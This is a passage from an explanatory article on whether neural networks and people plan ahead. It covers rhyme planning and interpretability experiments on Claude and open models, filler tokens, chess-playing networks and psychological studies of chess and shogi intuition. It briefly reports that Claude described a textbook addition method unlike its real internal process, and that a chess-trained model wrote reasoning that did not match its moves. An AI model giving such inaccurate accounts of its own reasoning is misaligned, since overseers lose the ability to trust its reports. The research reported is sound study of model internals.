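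The experiments don't show how often Claude plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because Claude doesn't always plan or because the substitute lacks features for some words. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The injections show that Claude can write toward a word that researchers insert, but they are weaker evidence of what it does without intervention.

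"Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, so Claude had more than one ending available. But nothing in the results suggests that it composed a line of verse for each and compared them. Cruz's evidence for competing lines of play in chess has the same gap.

### Whether other models do the same

Several groups have since looked for rhyme planning in open models, and they disagree about how much of it occurs. They divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later word, or its sound, that affects what it eventually writes. In backward planning, that representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead naturally to the ending.

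Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme and over lines ending in another, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. This technique, called steering, made most models produce the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme without it.

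To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". Without the first line, the model had no direct information about the rhyme, so if it still chose a rhyming word more often than chance, the second line must have been leading toward that rhyme. This happened in every model. Lines written under steering led toward the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines led toward the original one. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal, at least in models with a billion weights or more.

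Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion after testing Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They began with a simpler task, completing sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant", so the correct article depends on a noun it has not yet written. The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a".

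In the larger models, features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote the article. Removing such features made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the mid-sized models' mistakes. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". The models apparently write "a" by default and use the plan mainly to switch to "an". This is a clear case of a later word affecting an earlier one, though only the word immediately before it.

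For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen turned down the features for the original rhyme and turned up those for a new one. Their larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest ordinarily rhymed roughly 60% of the time. The steering also changed the lead-in, but did not make it fit the new rhyme better. With the steering still on, the model was equally likely to reach the new rhyme from the original lead-in or the new one. They conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but show little backward planning.

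Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Differences between the tests probably explain part of it. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison still pushed the model toward the new rhyme when it produced the last word, and the model may have been able to rhyme after almost any lead-in. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test is better at detecting a lead-in that favours one rhyme.

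But their test doesn't show how early in the line the planning begins. Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect in one model, Gemma2 9B, to two attention heads, which usually affected word choice only toward the end of the line. In Qwen-3 14B, Hanna and Ameisen also found occasional features for a particular rhyming word just before a short phrase such as "in the night". When they activated features like these in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote the whole phrase. Planning a few words ahead would account for both groups' results. There is less evidence that these models plan a whole line, as Claude did in the carrot poem.

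### A rhyme that probes can find but the model doesn't use

Ma and Rui looked in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models for something similar to Claude's planned words, which were active at the line break. In the largest model of each family, their probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, although the rhyming word was on average eight tokens away. In Gemma-3, the probe predicted the rhyme better at the line break than at the first token of the next line, by 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-weight model and 38 in the 27-billion-weight model.

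Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Doing this at layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B switched 63% of completions to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none switched. Those two models switched only when the patch was applied to the last word of the first line, so they seem to look back at that word whenever they need the rhyme.

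The estimate for Gemma is rough, since it comes from five pairs of prompts and has a margin of about 15 points either way, but the difference between the models is large. Ma and Rui's probes worked in all three models, though only one used the information at that location. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the information where the probe finds it, and this also applies to the probes for Leela's future moves.

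Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model Ma and Rui tested, doesn't use it, but Maar and colleagues could steer the smaller Gemma2 9B from there. A negative result at the line break doesn't rule out planning, because a model could keep a plan elsewhere. A model that reads the rhyme directly from the last word could still choose its next line to fit.

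In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the information to a few attention heads, as Jenner's team did in Leela. Five heads that read from the rhyming word accounted for about 90% of the effect of patching the whole line break. Patching any one of them alone had no measurable effect, so the chess experiments that patched single heads may have missed similar mechanisms.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears mainly in larger models because each kind of planning seems to need its own machinery, and a small model can reduce its errors more easily in other ways. The usual training method also hides the effects of poor planning. If the model fails to predict "an" because it didn't foresee "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning on text that the model writes itself, it would have to continue from its own mistakes. Maar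 and colleagues found that models trained further to follow instructions scored higher on their planning measures, which fits this idea but doesn't isolate the cause.

### Questions that need two facts

A model can also do several steps of unwritten reasoning without planning any text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, but a model might have learned to associate Dallas and "capital" directly with Austin.

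The features suggested that Claude did both. Some "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", and there was also a more direct route. To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". The prompt was unchanged, so the model must use the state as an intermediate result. Some other replacements, particularly those that weren't American states, worked only when the researchers made the injected features stronger than usual.

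Questions that combine unrelated facts leave less room for shortcuts. For example, a question could ask which element's atomic number equals the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Euler died at 76, so the answer is osmium, but few texts would connect the two. Asking for the year that element was discovered would add another dependent step. Early results suggest that recent models answer questions of this type more accurately when the prompt repeats the question, and that some still improve at 20 copies.

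A language model's unwritten reasoning can differ from the method a person would write down. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses something like a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

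The two routes run in parallel, so they use fewer layers than they would in sequence. Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In the problem $(4+5) \times 3$, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but other features detect that the expression continues, and Claude uses the 9 to get 27. A single forward pass can therefore include a short chain of dependent steps as well as parallel work.

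### How hard a problem can be without written work

Competition mathematics gives a rough idea of how much reasoning a language model can do without writing it down. One test gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, 907 mostly easy problems from American and Hungarian school competitions. Well-known problem sets were unsuitable because Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of their problems and did just as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, which strongly suggests it had memorised the answers. On the 907 problems, its accuracy fell steadily as the problems got harder.

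| What comes before the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| Repeated dots | 50% |
| The numbers from 1 to 300 | 51% |
| 300 words of meaningless Latin | 51% |
| Extra copies of the problem | 51% |
| Up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning | 91% |

This ability can be expressed as a time horizon, the amount of time a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. With five copies of the problem in the prompt, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a person three to four minutes. These times are only Opus 4.5's own estimates for a typical qualifier for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. They are also a poor guide to the number of steps inside the model, since a long multiplication may take a person a minute and the model only a few layers. Newer models may have longer horizons.

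The middle rows of the table are harder to explain. Filler text, such as a list of numbers, contains nothing about the problem, and the model doesn't choose it, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. The number of layers between question and answer therefore stays the same. But each filler token gets its own pass through the layers, and the model can do some of the work there and use it when it answers. Filler therefore adds room for parallel calculations.

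The Sokoban network can run more layers in sequence by standing still, but filler tokens only let a language model do more computation in parallel. Filler may still help with a mostly sequential problem if parts of it can be worked on separately or if the model can try more than one approach at once.

The gain from filler remained when researchers changed how the prompt described it, which suggests that the model doesn't improve just because it is told it has extra space to think. The gain is small, equivalent to extending the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3. Language models from before 2024 didn't benefit from filler unless they were specially trained to use it, and Claude 3 Opus was the first in this comparison to benefit measurably from having the problem repeated in the prompt. The test sets contain a lot of arithmetic, so it isn't clear whether the extra text helps with anything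 else.

Written reasoning is far more effective, raising accuracy from 45% to 91%. We would expect this from the limit on depth, but writing also lets the model check its work and start again, which may explain part of the gain.

### Chess from game records

Some language models can play chess although nobody designed them for it. Ruoss and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model, with chess networks. They gave it the moves so far in PGN, the standard text format for chess games, and it wrote the next move without writing out any reasoning first. This is close to single-pass play, except that a move can be more than one token long and so take more than one pass.

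The language model was rated 1755 against bots on Lichess, and Ruoss and colleagues report that it solved 66.5% of their puzzles. AlphaZero's policy network solved 56.1% of the same puzzles, and Leela's T82 policy network solved 88.6%. T82 in single-pass play was rated 469 points higher than the language model against bots, so the language model would be expected to score about 6 points in 100 games against T82. Still, 1755 is a respectable rating for a model that learned chess only as a small part of its training text. The puzzle score may overstate the model's ability, because Lichess puzzles come from real games and the model may have seen some of those games.

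A model that plays from a list of moves has to work out where the pieces are, whereas Leela receives the board directly. Ma and Rui point to earlier work on transformers that learned Othello, a simpler board game, from records of moves. Those networks represented the current board internally, and researchers could edit that representation to change which moves the network treated as possible. A language model that plays chess well probably does something similar. But representing the current board is not the same as looking ahead. Outside researchers can't repeat the Leela experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI hasn't released its weights.

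Later models didn't always play better. Ruoss and colleagues left out GPT-4 because earlier tests had found that it struggled to finish a game without making illegal moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that the leading models that write out their reasoning still made illegal moves and simple blunders in a 2025 exhibition on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. OpenAI's o3 won that event. Dionisopoulos and colleagues knew of no language model that had reached competition-level chess through written reasoning, though newer models may have done so since the paper appeared in the first half of 2026.

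Written reasoning helps less if each step is unreliable. In the number puzzle above, a model that often makes mistakes on individual steps will rarely reach the right answer after eight steps. A model that calculates a chess line in words has to keep track of the board after every move, and one misplaced piece can make the rest of the line useless.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues studied how training affects this, using Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights. They first trained copies of it on different kinds of chess data. One kind trained the model to give the best move immediately. Another trained it to give the best line, with four to six moves for both sides and the expected change in Stockfish's evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering and got a reward for a good answer.

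The models trained on the two kinds of data reached similar strength. But the model trained to give the best move immediately often wrote reasoning that didn't match the move it chose. It may have continued to pick moves by unwritten reasoning and learned to add explanations that had little to do with those moves. The model trained on full lines wrote reasoning consistent with its moves, and its training was more stable.

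A third kind of data described a tree search in words, including the weaker moves and the reasons for rejecting them. Training on this data alone made the model worse. Dionisopoulos and colleagues think too few of the tokens carried useful information about chess, because most belonged to stock phrases around the moves and evaluations. The result suggests that copying the wording of a search doesn't teach a model to search well. Small amounts of this data helped when combined with the other kinds.

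Their best model was trained first on a mixture of mostly single best moves, then on a mixture of mostly full lines. It beat gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model about 17 times its size, on several chess tests. The tasks were to give one move, pick the best or worst of five moves, or list legal moves. They didn't measure playing strength, so the results can't be compared with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating of 1755.

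## Comparison with human intuition in chess

Chess players, like language models, can answer at once or work a problem out step by step. A strong player often sees a promising move within a second and then calculates to check it. Writers on AI tend to compare the quick idea to a policy network's output and the calculation to a tree search. The comparison explains the algorithm well, but it only partly matches what psychologists have found in people.

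### Where the comparison comes from

Dual-process theory in psychology divides human thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and unconscious, and System 2, which is slow, conscious and follows rules. Daniel Kahneman popularized the terms in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* applied the distinction to games in 2017. It describes human learning as a loop in which intuition picks out a few lines worth analysing, and repeated analysis gradually improves intuition. In the paper's algorithm, a neural network takes the place of intuition and a tree search takes the place of analysis. Training the network to imitate the search corresponds to a person studying example problems.

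The paper's experiments on Hex show that this works as an engineering method. The network learned from a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, then won 87 of 162 games against that search while playing without search. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the plain search. Doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate to only 56%.

Silver and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method for AlphaGo Zero. Their method works whether or not people think the same way. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, compares learning to System 1 and planning to System 2, but adds that nobody knows how similar human and artificial thought processes are.

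If the comparison holds for people, experts should choose quick moves by a different process from the one they use in careful analysis, and practice should improve the quick process. A network that plays in a single pass should predict people's fast moves well. Thinking longer, which a policy network can't do, should help people find better moves. According to the 2017 paper, networks in the standard algorithms of the time chose actions "with no lookahead", so if intuition resembles such a network, it shouldn't involve look-ahead either.

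### Patterns or calculation

Psychologists were arguing about the roles of search and intuition in human chess long before these networks existed. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) traces the argument to 1946, when Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. He found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched, but stronger players rebuilt positions from memory more accurately. In 1973, Chase and Simon added scrambled boards and found that players remembered real positions better. They proposed that players store positions as small familiar patterns, or chunks. Some researchers define intuition as recognizing such patterns in long-term memory, a definition that *Exploring the brains of Baduk (Go) experts* repeats.

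Chess networks also depend on familiar positions, as Mészáros and colleagues found with unusual boards.

Other experiments suggest that calculation matters more. Researchers made players choose moves under time pressure or while counting backward, which should disrupt search but leave pattern recognition mostly intact. Experts' play worsened more than novices' play, although it should have worsened less if experts relied mainly on patterns. Studies that directly compared how experts and novices search have produced conflicting results. One proposal is that novices become experts by searching better, and experts then become grandmasters by recognizing patterns better. Kuperwajs and colleagues write that no theory yet specifies step by step how people plan in chess.

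### Shogi professionals who choose within seconds

In a 2011 *Science* paper, Xiaohong Wan, Keiji Tanaka and colleagues looked for intuition in the brains of people who play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *The Neural System of Postdecision Evaluation in Rostral Frontal Cortex* (Wan, Cheng and Tanaka, 2016) describes the same experiments in more detail. In a brain scanner, 17 professionals and 17 strong amateurs saw each checkmate problem for one second, then had two seconds to pick the first move from four options. The mates took 7 to 15 moves, counting both sides. Shogi professionals had composed the problems for the experiment, and the professionals in the scanner reported answering from memory only 8% of the time.

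After this, each player got up to eight seconds to search for the answer to 30 of the problems they had got wrong.

*Researchers uncover neural origins of expert intuition* (2011), RIKEN's announcement of its own team's research, reports that realistic shogi positions activated professionals' precuneus, in the parietal lobe. When professionals had to choose a move quickly, the head of the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain, was active. Amateurs showed no significant activity there. A second RIKEN report adds that when professionals had longer to think, their activity stayed within the cerebral cortex, as it did for amateurs in both the quick and the longer conditions.

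These results support the idea that experts have a separate process for quick choices. Practice also seems to develop this process. In a follow-up experiment, 19 novices practised a simplified shogi on a 5 × 5 board for about 40 minutes a day over 15 weeks, or roughly 70 hours. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Bownds's *Brain correlates of developing intuition* (2013), caudate activity grew along with the ability to find good moves quickly. Novices who performed better also tended to have more caudate activity.

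However, the quick and slow conditions differed in difficulty as well as time, because the slow condition used only problems that the player had already failed. The scanner also took one image of the brain every two seconds, which is too slow to separate the steps of a quick decision.

The three seconds in Wan's task may also leave time for some calculation. *Quick concurrent responses to global and local cognitive information underlie intuitive understanding* (Nakatani and Yamaguchi, 2014) found that one area of shogi experts' brains responded to real positions but not random ones within about 200 milliseconds. Further responses specific to real positions came at about 700 milliseconds. That would leave more than two seconds for other processing. The 2011 study's definition of intuition, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Chess experts use brain differently than amateurs* (2011), also requires only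 that the idea for a move come "without conscious search". The brain images therefore can't show whether intuition works without look-ahead.

### Planning depth in a simpler game

Chess is too complex for researchers to infer from a player's moves how far ahead the player looked. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, but its rules take a minute to learn.

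The researchers explained people's choices with a tree-search model. The model scores a position by counting features, such as partly completed rows, and repeatedly extends the line that currently looks best. It drops weak branches and ignores some features at random to imitate lapses of attention. The researchers adjusted the model to match each person's moves as closely as possible. They then measured planning depth as the length of the best line in the model's tree, counting both players' moves.

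In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one move between the first session and the last, even though they played faster. Their strength rose by 90 Elo. The researchers attribute 36 points of this to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked features, while slightly worse judgement of features lowered it by about 7 points. Planning depth also rose with experience among 1,000 people who played the game on a phone app.

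This result fits awkwardly with the comparison to AlphaZero, whose network gets better at suggesting moves and judging positions during training while its search procedure stays the same. The people in the laboratory improved in nearly the opposite way, by searching deeper without getting better at judging features. The app's players did get better at judging features, but they started out worse at it than the laboratory group. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect experts to gain from knowledge as well as search in chess, where useful patterns are much harder to discover.

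Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, present van Opheusden's study as a contribution to the old dispute over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from search. Its memory test suggests how the two might work together. Better players were more accurate at reconstructing the features that the model uses to judge positions. Van Opheusden's explanation is that if they also recognise those features faster, they can evaluate more positions per second and so look further ahead.

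Van Opheusden and colleagues also limited another group to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth increased with the time limit, but it was around five moves even at 5 seconds. If that estimate is roughly right, quick play still includes a good deal of look-ahead, although five seconds is much longer than an intuitive judgment needs. The estimate is probably too high, because people report looking less far ahead and the model often goes on searching after its choice has settled. A version of the model that stops earlier gives lower depths, but depth still increases with expertise.

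Extra time didn't make these players stronger. With 20 seconds they planned further ahead but overlooked more features, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

### Networks that predict what people play

If a policy network resembles intuition, it should be good at predicting human moves in fast games. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a transformer called Allie on 91 million blitz games from Lichess. Allie uses the players' ratings and the moves so far to predict the next move, how long the player will think and who will win. Its top choice matched the human move in 55.7% of 884,049 test positions. Monroe and colleagues reached 57.1% on the same positions with Maia-3, a network with 79 million weights, compared with Allie's 355 million. Maia-3 shares Leela-CF's basic design but learned from human games. Both Allie and Maia-3 achieved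 these scores in a single pass.

No network can predict human moves perfectly, because two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trains networks on the four-in-a-row game to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best accuracy any model could reach given how much people vary. Researchers can then look for positions where a network predicts people better than a psychological theory does, and work out what the theory lacks. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, this approach has led to additions to the theory, such as a bias in the opening moves. The network gives theories of human thinking a level of accuracy to aim for, but it doesn't explain how people choose their moves.

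Zhang and colleagues also combined Allie with a tree search. One version searched longer in positions where Allie predicted a person would think longer. They tested the versions in 7,483 games against people on Lichess. The last column shows how strongly each version performed against opponents rated about 2500.

| Version of Allie | Human moves matched | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|
| No search, move drawn at random from the policy's probabilities | 55.7% | 2136 |
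| No search, policy's top move for a 2500-rated player | – | 2260 |
| 50 simulations per move | 55.9% | 2318 |
| 50 simulations on average, more where people think longer | 55.9% | 2528 |

Search raised the performance rating by 58 to 392 points, depending on the versions compared, but raised the share of matched moves by only 0.2 percentage points. So the share of matched moves is a poor way to tell whether a player calculates. Most blitz positions probably have a move that looks natural and also proves sound when calculated. A network can predict those moves whether the person found them by intuition or by analysis.

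The gain from search was small on average, but it varied with skill. Search improved the predictions for players rated 2300 and above. This suggests that strong players calculate even in blitz, and that a single pass of Allie doesn't capture all of the result of that calculation.

Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual times, so a network that uses the same amount of computation on every position can still learn which positions make people stop and think. Allocating more of the search to those positions added 210 points against 2500-rated opponents, with the same average number of simulations. In more than 12 million Lichess games, Kuperwajs and colleagues similarly found that people think longer in positions where calculation is more useful, and that stronger players do this more.

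Human moves also depend on earlier positions in the game, which would be of little use to an ideal player. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted human moves substantially better when it received the previous seven positions as well as the current one. They suggest this is because people form plans and reveal their weaknesses as the game goes on.

### Concepts that networks and people share

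A network and a person could choose the same move for different reasons, so researchers have also compared the concepts they represent. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), which Monroe and colleagues cite, used linear probes to identify chess concepts in AlphaZero. A linear probe only takes a fixed weighted sum of a network's activations. If it can recover a concept that takes some computation to derive from the board, the network must have already done most of that computation. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so any human concepts it learned must have come from the rules and its own play.

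As with Leela's future moves, finding a concept with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it to choose its moves. Probing also favours human concepts, because researchers can only build a probe for something they have already thought of.

Monroe and colleagues avoided this limitation when they examined Maia-3. They broke its activations into 8,192 features without specifying any concepts in advance, then looked at the positions where individual features were most active. Many features corresponded to named tactics, such as forks and pins. Others made sense only after the researchers saw which square had activated them. But Maia-3 learned from human games, so its overlap with human ideas is less surprising than AlphaZero's.

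In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that people might not already have, and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving the positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge beyond what people already have, and that people can learn it.

Four grandmasters are too few to show how well this would work for other players. They may also have used the new ideas in conscious analysis, so their improvement doesn't show that their intuition had come to resemble AlphaZero's policy. It does show that at least some of what AlphaZero learned from self-play can help a person choose a move, so the gap between network and human knowledge isn't simply one of incompatible concepts.

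### Experience, time and mistakes

Human players learn from far fewer games than the network does. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, or one for every 240 that AlphaZero played in training. The shogi novices developed their caudate response after only about 70 hours of practice, although on a much smaller board. People also learn from books, teachers and their own analysis, and they already understand ideas such as threats and traps, while a network that starts from random weights has to discover all of this.

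Another difference is that a person who doubts their first idea can take more time to think, even though that idea may come as automatically as a policy network's answer. In the shogi experiments, Wan and colleagues found that areas at the front of the brain became active after players had chosen a move, more strongly when they were unsure of it. The same areas became active when players deliberately reconsidered a problem. A policy network may assign a low probability to its top move, but single-pass play does not use that information.

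Networks and people make different mistakes. Without search, Allie scored only 11% against players rated above 2400, and Zhang and colleagues report that it lost pieces in ways that strong players don't. A person who checked every capture near the king would quickly find the mate in one that BT4 ranked second.

In the four-in-a-row model, many human errors come from random lapses of attention, so the same person might see a threat one day and miss it the next. People also have systematic blind spots, and the model may count some of those as lapses. A network that plays its top move after a single pass makes the same mistake every time it is given the same position, so its mistakes can't be random lapses.

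### What look-ahead in a single pass implies

The comparison with System 1 assumed that a policy network doesn't look ahead. The Leela experiments give good reason to doubt this, at least for difficult tactical puzzles.

One conclusion is that intuition and search are less distinct than their names suggest. Both can take later moves into account, but they differ in how many steps they can follow, how many lines they can compare and whether they can continue when the answer is unclear. Under this view, dual-process theory could still be right about people, since it defines its two systems partly by consciousness and effort, which the experiments on Leela don't address. But a fast, automatic answer would no longer be evidence that a system hasn't looked ahead.

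Chess experts train their intuition partly on their own analysis, much as AlphaZero trains its policy on the results of its searches. If that training can build some look-ahead into a network, it might do the same in a brain, and a grandmaster's first impression of a position might include a short calculation that the grandmaster isn't aware of.

Some findings make this plausible. Brain recordings reviewed by Kuperwajs and colleagues contain sequences of activity that seem to represent future steps, 40 to 200 milliseconds apart, or 5 to 25 steps per second. A slower process, which may be closer to how people consciously experience planning, takes about 800 milliseconds per step. These recordings come from much simpler tasks than shogi or chess, but they show that simulation doesn't have to be slow. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* makes a related proposal about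 beginners. It contrasts its model of an intuitive player with an expert model that searches about five moves deep, so even an untrained first judgement may involve a brief, shallow simulation.

Intuition could also contain information about the future without calculating anything at the time. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the successor representation, a stored summary of which situations tend to follow the current one. A player with such a summary might sense that a rook usually ends up on h4 in positions like this, without following the moves that take it there. This would be hard to distinguish from very fast calculation from the outside, and the experiments on Leela leave the same ambiguity.

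The case for revising the contrast is stronger than the claim about people, which needs evidence from people, because a single network that looks ahead is enough to show that fast, automatic choices can involve looking ahead. Researchers could show shogi professionals a problem for one second, then flash a faint dot on the square where a later move of the solution would land. If the players detected the dot faster there than on other squares, their first impression would probably include that move. They might instead have a habit of watching certain squares. To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could add versions of the problem in which a distant piece spoils the combination, where the advantage should disappear if the players are looking ahead.
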